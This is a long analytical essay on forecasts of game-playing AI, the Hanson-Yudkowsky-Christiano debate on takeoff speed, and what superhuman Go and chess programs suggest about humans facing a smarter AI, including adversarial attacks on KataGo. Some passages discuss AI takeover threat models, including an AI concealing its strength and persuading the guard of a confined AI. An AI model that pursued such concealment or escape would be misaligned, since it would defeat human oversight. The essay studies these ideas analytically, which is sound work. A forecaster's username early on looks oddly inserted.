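| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, seeing only the screen | About 2022 | Late: no win over a top-ten player by the end of November 2023 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | About 2025 | Early: Agent57 passed the testers' baseline on the usual 57 games in 2020 |
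| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | About 2034 | Not yet due |

The StarCraft result comes from a Metaculus question, SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050's *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players* (2019), which was easier to satisfy than the survey's version because the program did not have to play from the screen. The survey's Go item asked when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. This was much harder than what AlphaGo had done, so AlphaGo had not already proved the forecast wrong. Even AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games, far more than anyone plays in a lifetime.

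These researchers were too optimistic about two games and too pessimistic about one. Three results are too few to measure a bias, but they count against the common inference from AlphaGo that experts always underestimate AI, and that general AI must therefore arrive before they expect it. People remember Coulom's forecast because AlphaGo made it famous, while the Angry Birds forecast got no such publicity. The errors also seem to depend on how much effort went into each game. DeepMind worked on Atari for years, but little suggests that any company put comparable resources into Angry Birds.

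Go should also have been much easier to forecast than general AI. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, and researchers had decades of results from programs and a scale for comparing them with people. Even so, informed estimates made within about a year of each other ranged from at most five years to about ten. General AI has no agreed endpoint or single scale, so forecasts of it should have wider margins of error in both directions. Brundage concluded from this that forecasters should publish explicit models with different assumptions about effort, data and hardware, instead of relying on experts' intuitions.

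The Fan Hui match also shows that public forecasts can lag behind private results. When Metaculus opened its question in December 2015, DeepMind had not yet announced the match, so forecasters were estimating the chance of something the company had already achieved.

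## Do the Go results make a sudden takeoff more likely?

The Go results make a sudden takeoff somewhat more likely, because they showed that a simple learning system can far surpass the best humans within about two years without redesigning itself. They are only weak evidence that a small team could do the same with general AI, because few people were working on Go, while companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

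Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing about takeoff since 2008, so both had views on record before AlphaGo appeared.

### The 2008 dispute

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's posts from a blog they shared. They disagreed about whether one system, built by one small team, could outgrow the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky thought a sudden takeoff could happen. Like I. J. Good, he expected that an AI would become good enough at AI design to keep improving itself. He thought this self-improvement might take weeks or even hours, though he wrote that his argument would still hold if it took two years. He believed that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that a few deep insights could produce a much better design. His main example was human evolution. Humans can do far more than chimpanzees,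 and he attributed most of the difference to better design.

Hanson thought capability depends mainly on accumulated knowledge and on many parts that different people develop and trade. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He thought few investors would believe such a plan, and he saw no reason to believe it of an AI project. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

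He also questioned the amount of growth involved. He guessed that an unimportant AI would have to become more than 10^20 times as capable to take over the world. That takes about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours if it happens in a week. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect that much growth in a week. He thought an AI might need some years to reach a critical point, and would then improve by a factor of 100 to a million before it could build advanced nanotechnology.

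Hanson also doubted the mathematical argument for runaway self-improvement. If two things speed each other up and nothing else matters, their growth can accelerate without limit. But in a real economy, dozens of factors affect one another, many with diminishing returns, and the economy as a whole usually grows at a steady exponential rate.

### Yudkowsky's argument from Go

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, applied the debate to the match against Lee Sedol while it was still going on. In October 2017, after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, he returned to the subject. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, called the new program "an element of evidence" for his side. The two pieces together rest on four premises:

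1. The architecture was simple. AlphaGo Zero combined one neural network with search and used no hand-made features, and DeepMind had already used similar learning methods on dozens of Atari games.
2. DeepMind discarded human Go knowledge, which people had built up over many centuries, and the program became stronger.
3. One laboratory got far ahead of everyone else. It did not need to trade components with the companies that sold Go programs, and it stayed ahead even after publishing how the first version worked.
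4. Progress was very fast without self-improvement. In two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, because people improved and simplified the design.

Yudkowsky concluded that capability can grow quickly in one place even before AI systems start to improve themselves. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he thought the Go results would have looked different if progress had to be slow, specific to each field, and dependent on a large market in components. He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because events had been more extreme than his position.

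The facts behind the premises are mostly right, but Yudkowsky left out the large amount of hardware used for training. His 2017 piece opens by noting that AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs, but that was only what it needed to play, and training took roughly 1,500 times as much hardware. DeepMind's lead therefore depended on Google's hardware as well as on insight. Later in the piece, Yudkowsky did acknowledge that others might be unable to copy the program because they lacked TPUs, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

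The premise about human knowledge is the hardest to extend beyond Go. A Go program that has the rules can play millions of games against itself and use the rules to determine who won each one. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and pointed out that people had the same rules but needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argued that anyone who still expected slow progress must now assume that the wider world contains vital facts that even a very fast AI cannot learn quickly. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because the world would end if people relied on it and it was false, and he wanted people to write it down and look for evidence against it.

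The assumption is more reasonable than he made it sound. AlphaGo Zero could learn quickly because a computer can simulate a game of Go in about a minute. A drug trial or a new factory takes months or years, however fast the people or machines running it can think. The assumption is weaker for tasks done entirely on a computer, such as writing software and most AI research.

Yudkowsky partly withdrew one of his 2016 points. He had written that programs were about as good as the best human players for only "a week in late January". After AlphaGo lost the fourth game to Lee, he added a note that the period in which a machine is partly superhuman but people can still exploit its flaws might be longer than he had thought. If the same is true of general AI, people would have more time to react.

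### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered both pieces. In 2016 he compared the progress of firms with that of nations. A firm's progress is often uneven because it can gain a lot from one secret innovation by a small team. A nation grows much more steadily because it combines the work of many firms, and no single innovation makes much difference to the total. A Go program has about the same range of abilities as an ordinary software product, so a sudden gain by one team was not unusual. General AI would have to do almost every mental task that matters to an economy, so Hanson expected its progress to resemble a nation's, with many teams contributing and none very far ahead.

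In 2017 he focused on AlphaGo Zero's simplicity. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists and linear regression, which predicts one quantity from others. AlphaGo Zero was another. People still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing that complexity is their main difficulty. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last, or nearly the last, tool that general AI would need. He thought that even the team that found the last one would not get far ahead of the rest of the world, because simple tools would not be enough by themselves.

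This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AlphaGo Zero was nearly a general AI, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore the result, as Hanson nearly did. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had done more than add a tool to the list, because it had replaced a complicated combination of parts with a simpler system that played better. That is some evidence that the same could happen elsewhere, though one game isn't enough to tell how often.

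Hanson said he would be persuaded by a dataset of software projects showing that some kind of AI program had a wider economic scope and made larger single gains than other software does. He also thought the best evidence about whether broad systems must be complex would come from the strongest broad systems. A reader who leaned towards his side similarly proposed checking whether AI systems become more capable over a long period without becoming more complex.

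Yudkowsky's position is harder to test before general AI arrives. In a September 2021 discussion of takeoff with Christiano and Cotra, he named one fact that would have changed his view. If human intelligence had come from adding more of the same brain tissue, with predictable returns, he would consider intelligence less dangerous and less different from other technologies. But observing AI can't settle how human intelligence evolved.

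### Small problems and large industries

By then Paul Christiano had become the main defender of gradual takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in that role, partly because Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, a prospect that looked less and less likely. Christiano's version does not depend on that forecast, and it explains the Go results better.

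Christiano thought his explanation for why progress jumped in Go but not in chess applied to technology in general. A well-funded newcomer to a neglected problem can make several years' progress at once, but a valuable technology attracts so many people that each new improvement adds less. He summed up the disagreement as "innovation" against "industry". An innovation can appear suddenly, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, but it is usually not very useful at first. By the time it matters to the economy, it has become an industry and improves more predictably.

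Yudkowsky thought general AI would be more like the aeroplane or the atomic bomb. Christiano thought the bomb was about the most extreme plausible case. He noted that even the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and that the United States was already spending more on munitions than any other country.

Christiano accepted that if AI's ability to improve AI developed as AlphaZero's ability to play did, a takeoff would be extremely fast. He doubted it would develop that way, because weaker systems would be able to do the same work earlier, only more slowly. He proposed asking how long a given AI would need to foom with no human help, and guessed that this time might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so an AI that could foom in two years would exist about 13 years before one that could do it in two hours, and the slower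 takeoff would happen first. Yudkowsky instead expected a threshold below which an AI could not foom in any amount of time. Soon after crossing it, an AI could foom quickly.

The most extreme takeoff that Christiano found plausible also began gradually. He imagined AI output doubling once a year while people did the research. Once AI took over the research, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three, and so on. Since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months, growth would become unlimited within a year if nothing slowed it down. He thought this unlikely but coherent. It would still follow years of visible progress, unlike a takeoff started by a team working unnoticed in a basement.

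Christiano objected when Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as evidence against his view. He thought large jumps became less likely as more people worked on a problem, but never impossible, and he said AlphaGo had not particularly surprised him. If Yudkowsky thought gradualists made bad predictions, Christiano wanted him to bet on something that had not happened yet.

He was right that AlphaGo does not refute his theory, because Go was a neglected problem. But he had also agreed that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the trend, and a jump that a theory merely permits is only weak evidence for it. To test the theory, someone has to say in advance how neglected a problem is.

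### The dispute over EfficientZero

Christiano and Yudkowsky got a chance to do something like this in November 2021, when university researchers released EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learned each Atari game from 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play. The agents discussed earlier had trained on at least several weeks' worth of play.

EfficientZero got more information out of each step. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and move probabilities, but nobody tells it what its internal state should look like after a move. EfficientZero adds a check. It predicts the next internal state from the current one, then compares that prediction with the state it computes from the next picture on the screen. Using h for the network that turns pictures into states and g for the one that predicts what follows a move, training pushes the program towards

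g(h(oₜ), aₜ) ≈ h(oₜ₊₁)

where oₜ is what it sees at time t and aₜ is the action it takes. A reward is a single number, whereas an internal state consists of at least several hundred, so the program has much more to learn from at every step.

The researchers reported average scores 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the best earlier result. Yudkowsky thought this figure meant little, because a ratio of scores does not show how far ahead a system is. He wanted to know how much more practice the earlier programs would have needed to do as well. The independent writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of present-day AI, because it came from what Yudkowsky considered the part of the field closest to general AI, and DeepMind had worked on it seriously.

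Christiano replied that MuZero had never been the best program at learning from so little play. The best had been SPR, from a small academic group, which already predicted its own internal states but did not search. EfficientZero combined this kind of prediction with MuZero's search, and he thought anyone working in the area would have expected the combination to do well. He roughly estimated that the amount of practice needed had fallen by a factor of 4 one year and 2 the next, so he did not find another factor of 4 remarkable.

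Christiano's estimates allow a rough calculation of how far EfficientZero was ahead of the trend. Gains of a factor of 4 and then 2 make a factor of 8 in two years, or about 2.8 a year. At that rate, a further factor of 4 would take 16 months. If it took 12, EfficientZero was four months ahead. Christiano suspected that the true gain was larger than 4. If it was 10, EfficientZero was about 15 months ahead. Either lead was much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's.

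Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a harder problem for Christiano. DeepMind saw learning from less data as a step towards general AI, and it had put real effort into Atari with Agent57 and MuZero. Ngo argued that if DeepMind had still neglected this test, even companies trying to build general AI could overlook important improvements. Christiano wasn't surprised that DeepMind had neglected it, because he thought the test had little to do with how people learn games and almost no economic value. Yudkowsky answered that the last step to general AI might also come from an area that few people had thought worth much effort.

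At this point the two had found their underlying disagreement. Christiano agreed that his view depended on world-changing AI coming from a mainstream field, with far more people working on it than worked on language models in 2021. He said that an important application of AI that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. EfficientZero would have counted if it had been the crucial ingredient for useful robots. By itself it surprised him only slightly, and he pointed out that anyone who counts such cases against him also has to count in his favor the many papers that beat earlier results by a modest amount.

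### What has happened since

Large language models have since provided a better test than any game, because they can do many kinds of work. They support Yudkowsky's premise about simple architecture, since most of them use one design, the transformer, which also works for images and speech. By late 2021 he was saying he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity general systems needed and how quickly they improved with more compute. He had argued to Hanson that fast progress would come from self-improvement, but now thought scaling alone might take AI past human level. He added that this made it more plausible the world would spend some time with such systems before any foom began.

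That concession separates fast progress from sudden, local takeoff, two things that Go had combined. With language models, companies have made fast progress by using ever more hardware, which is expensive and hard to hide. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which revisited the 2008 debate about fifteen years later, gives Hanson the better record on this point. Yudkowsky had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. He has since blamed the heavy use of compute on the limitations of researchers, who have not found better methods. He may be right, but if those limitations persist, takeoff will still depend on large data centres.

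The premise about discarding human knowledge has held up worst. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their designers have not been able to discard it the way AlphaGo Zero's designers discarded human games. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* called game-playing AI the exception, since the systems behind the current excitement rely heavily on imitating people. But Hanson was only partly right about knowledge. He had thought highly of Cyc, a project in which people entered facts about the world by hand, and Yudkowsky correctly expected it to fail. Human knowledge turned out to be essential, but a simple learning method could absorb it from ordinary text.

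No company has a lead in general AI like the one DeepMind had in Go. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models tied for first place in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. Investment is also spread across several companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Christiano expected few large jumps in a crowded field like this. A secret breakthrough is still possible, but whoever made one would start only slightly ahead of rivals with similar systems and hardware.

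Progress in AI overall also looks more like progress in an industry than like progress in Go. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. The rate then stayed roughly constant. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows fast progress that sped up once, but no jump equal to several years of progress.

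Yudkowsky replies that a smooth average doesn't show when AI will be able to do a particular dangerous thing, and he expects that people could draw smooth graphs even as the world ended. One forecast from the 2021 exchange supports him. He thought theorem proving might be due for a breakthrough like AlphaGo's combination of neural networks and tree search, and he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to about 8% after looking at problems from recent contests. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard.

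Yudkowsky thought this event was at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so it should shift the odds between their views by at least a factor of two, which is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's. But the way it happened fits Christiano's theory better, because the winning systems were language models from two of the largest AI companies and reached the same standard within days of each other.

None of this tests Yudkowsky's original argument, because neither AlphaGo nor the language models of the early 2020s did much to design their successors. That has begun to change. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. AI agents did less well in an outside test by Kirgis and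 colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave them the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

Even if Anthropic's figure is accurate, it implies only a modest effect so far. If Claude's 26% took no time and the other 74% went no faster than before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude's share were 90%, research would be 10 times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come late, as AI took over the last parts of the work. This is partly why Yudkowsky expects a threshold. Christiano would expect other companies to reach the same stage at nearly the same time, as they did with the olympiad.

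## What does losing to a superhuman player show about facing a smarter AI?

Anyone who plays chess against Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict its moves. The Elo formula similarly calculates the expected result from the players' ratings alone. Yudkowsky argues that people should also expect to lose a conflict with an AI much smarter than they are, even if nobody could describe the plan that would beat them. He and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, use chess to make this point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

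The comparison with a superhuman player is a reply to the question of exactly how an AI would win. People could prepare for any plan they can describe, so failing to think of a winning plan is poor evidence that none exists. But the argument works only if superior skill outweighs whatever advantages people start with and such a conflict is enough like a game.

### Yudkowsky's post on the Lee Sedol match

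In his March 2016 post, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo's first games against Lee Sedol to illustrate several ideas about very capable AI, including instrumental efficiency. A player is instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer, if the observer cannot predict its mistakes, though it may still make some. Yudkowsky compared this to share prices, which can turn out to be far too high or too low, although an ordinary person cannot tell in advance which. If a professional thought move X was best and AlphaGo played Y, he concluded that X was worse or Y was better than the professional believed.

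People used to describe early chess programs by their habits, such as moving the queen a lot. As programs improved, these descriptions stopped working, and the best explanation of a move became that it would lead to a win. Yudkowsky thought people should likewise predict a very capable AI by asking which action would best achieve its goal.

He also described strong cognitive uncontainability, in which people cannot recognize a good strategy even when they see it. His example was someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Evaporating water might seem sensible to them, because sweat cools the body, but a diagram of an air conditioner would look like nonsense without knowing how pressure and heat are related. More time to think would not help, because they would reject the right option. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game was a mild case, since professionals at first took it for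 a mistake.

The third idea was that a lead may be invisible until the end. AlphaGo tried to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a move with a 90% chance of winning by half a point over one with an 80% chance of winning by twenty. It didn't need to build up the visible territory that people use to judge who is ahead, so Lee may have been steadily losing while the board looked even. The discussion thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes a guest in Google's VIP room who saw Hassabis pass his phone around about three hours into a game, when AlphaGo's statistics showed a confident win. Lee resigned about half an hour later, so the statistics gave fairly short notice of the result in that game.

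Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaGo was probably not hiding its lead. It had trained against itself and did not model its opponent as a person. He expected that a smarter AI whose goals differed from its makers' would have a reason to hide its strength.

In the note he added after AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he called the post "at least partially invalidated". He described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its strange moves were too good for people to understand but a few were bad. He also thought the even-looking games might have been a side effect of Monte Carlo tree search rather than a sign of superior play. He did not withdraw the argument for chess, where he thought programs had passed this flawed stage years earlier.

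### Chess without a rook or a queen

An AI in conflict with humanity would presumably start with far fewer resources. Chess players have long tested how far skill can make up for a material disadvantage by playing odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

Ordinary programs play below their best in odds games because they assume that the opponent will find the best replies. A program that is a rook down loses against perfect play whatever it does, so it has little basis for choosing one move over another. Volunteers at Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's design, have trained networks for odds games. In the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the contributor Kolby Mcgowan explains that a network plays a piece down against another network that imitates people. The two never swap colours, so the program learns odds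 play for one side and human play for the other. It can then search for lines in which a person is likely to go wrong.

More search helped these programs only up to a point. *Search-contempt* (2025) puts the limit at around 800 positions for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. Beyond that, the program began to play like an ordinary engine and got worse at odds games. The likely reason, according to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, is that a deep search would refute the program's own best ideas by finding correct replies that a human opponent would probably have missed. The search method in *Search-contempt* reduced this problem and added about 150 Elo points against people online.

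Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the most careful test so far. In November 2025, 17 people played the program, which started each game without a rook. The strongest was an international master rated 2,463, and the average rating was 2,166. Each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and the organizers offered prize money and guarded against cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics processor. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which corresponds to a rating of 2,321.

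The winners had to play almost perfectly. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's, and nobody who scored below 97% won. Leela usually complicated the position and gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close.

Leela Chess Zero combined this event with other results to estimate how strong a person must be for an even match in slow games:

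| Leela starts without | Human rating for an even match |
|---|---|
| A knight | About 2,600 |
| A rook | About 2,400 |
| Two knights | About 2,000 |

The last figure is the least certain. Without its knights, Leela scored one win, three draws and one loss, partly against children whose ratings probably understated their strength, so the estimate depends on a guess about adult opponents. Still, the table suggests that a strong club player with two extra knights could hold their own against a program that would beat the world champion in nearly every game played without a handicap.

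People do much worse when they have less time. In blitz games, mostly with three minutes each and two seconds added per move, the same program without a rook scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50. That corresponds to a rating of 2,909, almost 600 points higher than in the slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a harder test for the program, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. The organizer offered $300 to the first titled player to win more than half of 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters and nine international masters played with three minutes each and one second added per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2,700 at blitz, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day.

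These results support Yudkowsky's argument in fast games, where a program can overcome an enormous disadvantage even against experts. But in slow games, the best players should usually win with an extra rook. If a player rated 2,400 would break even at those odds, the Elo formula predicts that a player of Carlsen's 2019 strength would score about 93% of the points. This figure is rough because the break-even estimate comes from few games, mostly against weaker opponents.

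The odds programs also show how much a player gains by modeling its opponent well. AlphaGo played Lee as if he were another AlphaGo. An AI that had practiced against realistic imitations of people might beat people from positions that an ordinary engine would evaluate as lost.

### Two stones against KataGo

Go players give odds by letting the weaker player place extra stones before the game begins. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program and learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Shin had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

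Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* describes how this plan failed in the first game. KataGo's second move was one people hardly ever play. Shin thought it might have lost the program about one point, but it made a month of his preparation useless, and he later resigned when he was almost 29 points behind. In this case, a top professional could see that a move was probably a mistake, but it still left him worse off.

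Shin won the second game by 4½ points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* credits an opening sequence of more than 50 moves, a type that players have adopted from Go programs. Shin played it without error, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. He also won the deciding game, by 11½ points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought even one win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested that a person might need a six-stone handicap.

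Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and three games are too few to show whether he could. Even if he had only a one-in-three chance of winning each game, he would win at least two of three about 26% of the time (3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27). But the result does suggest that six stones would be far too many.

It also supports Christiano's point that self-play ratings exaggerate differences at the top. AlphaGo Zero's rating was about 1,700 points above Lee's assumed level, which would be more than seven stones at 230 points a stone. KataGo is probably at least as strong as AlphaGo Zero was. Another possible explanation is that a stone is worth much more between players who make few mistakes.

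Shin said that KataGo was "too perfect", because it took no desperate risks when it was behind. Unlike Leela's odds networks, it had not learned to steer people towards errors, so a program trained for handicap Go might do better. Before the match, Shin had said that people cannot beat AI without a handicap.

### How a weak program beats KataGo

By then people had beaten KataGo in even games, using a trick that another program had discovered. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they called an adversary, to exploit KataGo's weaknesses rather than to play well in general.

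Their method resembles AlphaZero's. The main change is that the adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches, it predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's network, where an ordinary self-play program would use its own. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't give the adversary access to its weights. The adversary started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, because a beginner would never beat the full-strength program and so would have little to learn from.

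The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules KataGo had trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed before removing them, and the adversary then passed and won. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo used.

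The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against this version, and it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, surround the ring and capture it. KataGo normally estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary had the kind of invisible lead Yudkowsky describes, even though KataGo was the superhuman player.

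Search helped KataGo only a little. The cyclic adversary won all 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. At 10 million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, but it could beat KataGo, which could beat professionals, who could in turn beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this circle, because each player would have to be rated above the next. Elo predicts results well between players who play in ordinary ways, but it can fail completely when one player has looked for a particular weakness in the other.

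People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server in more than 90% of his games, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Others have used cyclic attacks to beat several more leading Go programs.

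Pelrine's wins are strong evidence against the idea that a much better player must be instrumentally efficient. But professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. They found it by training a program against a copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. People facing an unfamiliar AI without a copy to practice against would be in a much worse position.

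### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the updated program at 4,096 simulations, still using a cyclic attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more cyclic positions. They trained another copy over nine rounds, and in each round an adversary learned to beat KataGo before KataGo learned to beat the adversary. They also replaced KataGo's usual neural network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

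| Defended program | Simulations per move | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | Cyclic | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | Cyclic | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% |

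In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents KataGo from taking a stone back. The attack took only 6% as much compute as training the program it beat.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The *Beyond the Board* summary of the work reports that the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 version drops from 65% to 27% when KataGo runs 65,536 simulations. The adversary that won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds won only 4% at 4,096 simulations. But a person who understands cyclic attacks can easily avoid all the variants, and none of these programs learned to do so. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is responsible because it can settle into a narrow range of play, as Tesauro had noted.

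A later defense looks better but was tested less rigorously. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined transformer layers with the usual kind. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this cut the estimated chance of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. However, they did not train a new adversary against their network, which is how the earlier defenses were defeated. KataGo released its first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026, eight days after Shin's final game. The new networks are stronger, but the results of Tseng and colleagues give little reason to expect that the new architecture alone will remove the weakness.

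For someone hoping to resist a smarter AI, this record is only partly encouraging. An AI can be far better than people on average and still have a flaw that lets a person beat it. But every successful attacker practiced many times on a program that did not change in response. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against one known attack takes few resources, so an AI that could learn from its first defeat might not lose the same way again. AI companies can also use the attackers' methods before they release a system, because they have copies to test. It is harder to know when they have found enough of the flaws.

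### What people learned from Go programs

Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot evaluate superhuman strategies raises the question of how long that remains true. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), the researcher Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move played with the chance after alternative moves.

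Scientific American reports that the quality of professional Go players' decisions stayed about level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's 2016 and 2017 matches. Professionals also started playing new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones, so the programs seem to have helped people find better ideas as well as more of them. This is a correlation over time, but the timing of the rise after such a long plateau makes other explanations less likely.

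Since a program judged the moves, players could have raised their scores by imitating programs. According to the essayist Henrik Karlsson, Shin and colleagues estimated that about 40% of the improvement came from moves players could have memorized from a program, and the other 60% from better moves where players departed from the program's choice. Karlsson first took the data to mean that the weakest professionals had overtaken the best players of the past. He corrected this after Gwern Branwen pointed out that the graph showed only the average quality of moves.

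The improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo's success, around when the open-source Go program Leela Zero became available. AlphaGo's published games showed people which moves it had played, but with Leela Zero they could also try a different reply and see how the program would answer. A strong amateur who commented on Karlsson's essay thought this explained the improvement, because it is hard to learn from a move until you see why the tempting reply fails. Karlsson suspected that the number of examples mattered more.

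Go players were therefore less like the person in the eleventh century than Yudkowsky's example suggests. They already knew the rules and could check a line of play once they saw it, and within a few years they were using strategies that had baffled professionals. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on Shin Jin-seo's match for Korean viewers, told The Korea Times that without ten years of such training, even three stones would have been difficult. Players still lose to the programs without a handicap, despite all the help they have had from them. Go programs answered every question, and doing so did not put them at a disadvantage. People could not count on an AI in conflict with them to explain its strategy, or on having years to study it.

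### How a conflict would differ from a game

Players of Go and chess know all the rules, and nothing outside the board can affect the result, but nobody has complete rules for how economies, computer networks or human minds behave. Yudkowsky thinks this difference strengthens his conclusion, because if a program can surprise experts in a game they understand completely, a smarter AI should find still more surprising strategies where people know less. One of his examples is the mind of a person guarding a confined AI, since nobody understands brains well enough to know what might persuade the guard.

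This reply works well for the claim that a smarter AI would surprise people, but less well for the claim that it would win. The AI would not know all the rules either. Like Wiener's war machine, it could not practice on real wars, though it could practice some relevant skills, such as breaking into computers. How certain people should be of losing therefore depends on what the AI has to do to win, which the chess analogy leaves out.

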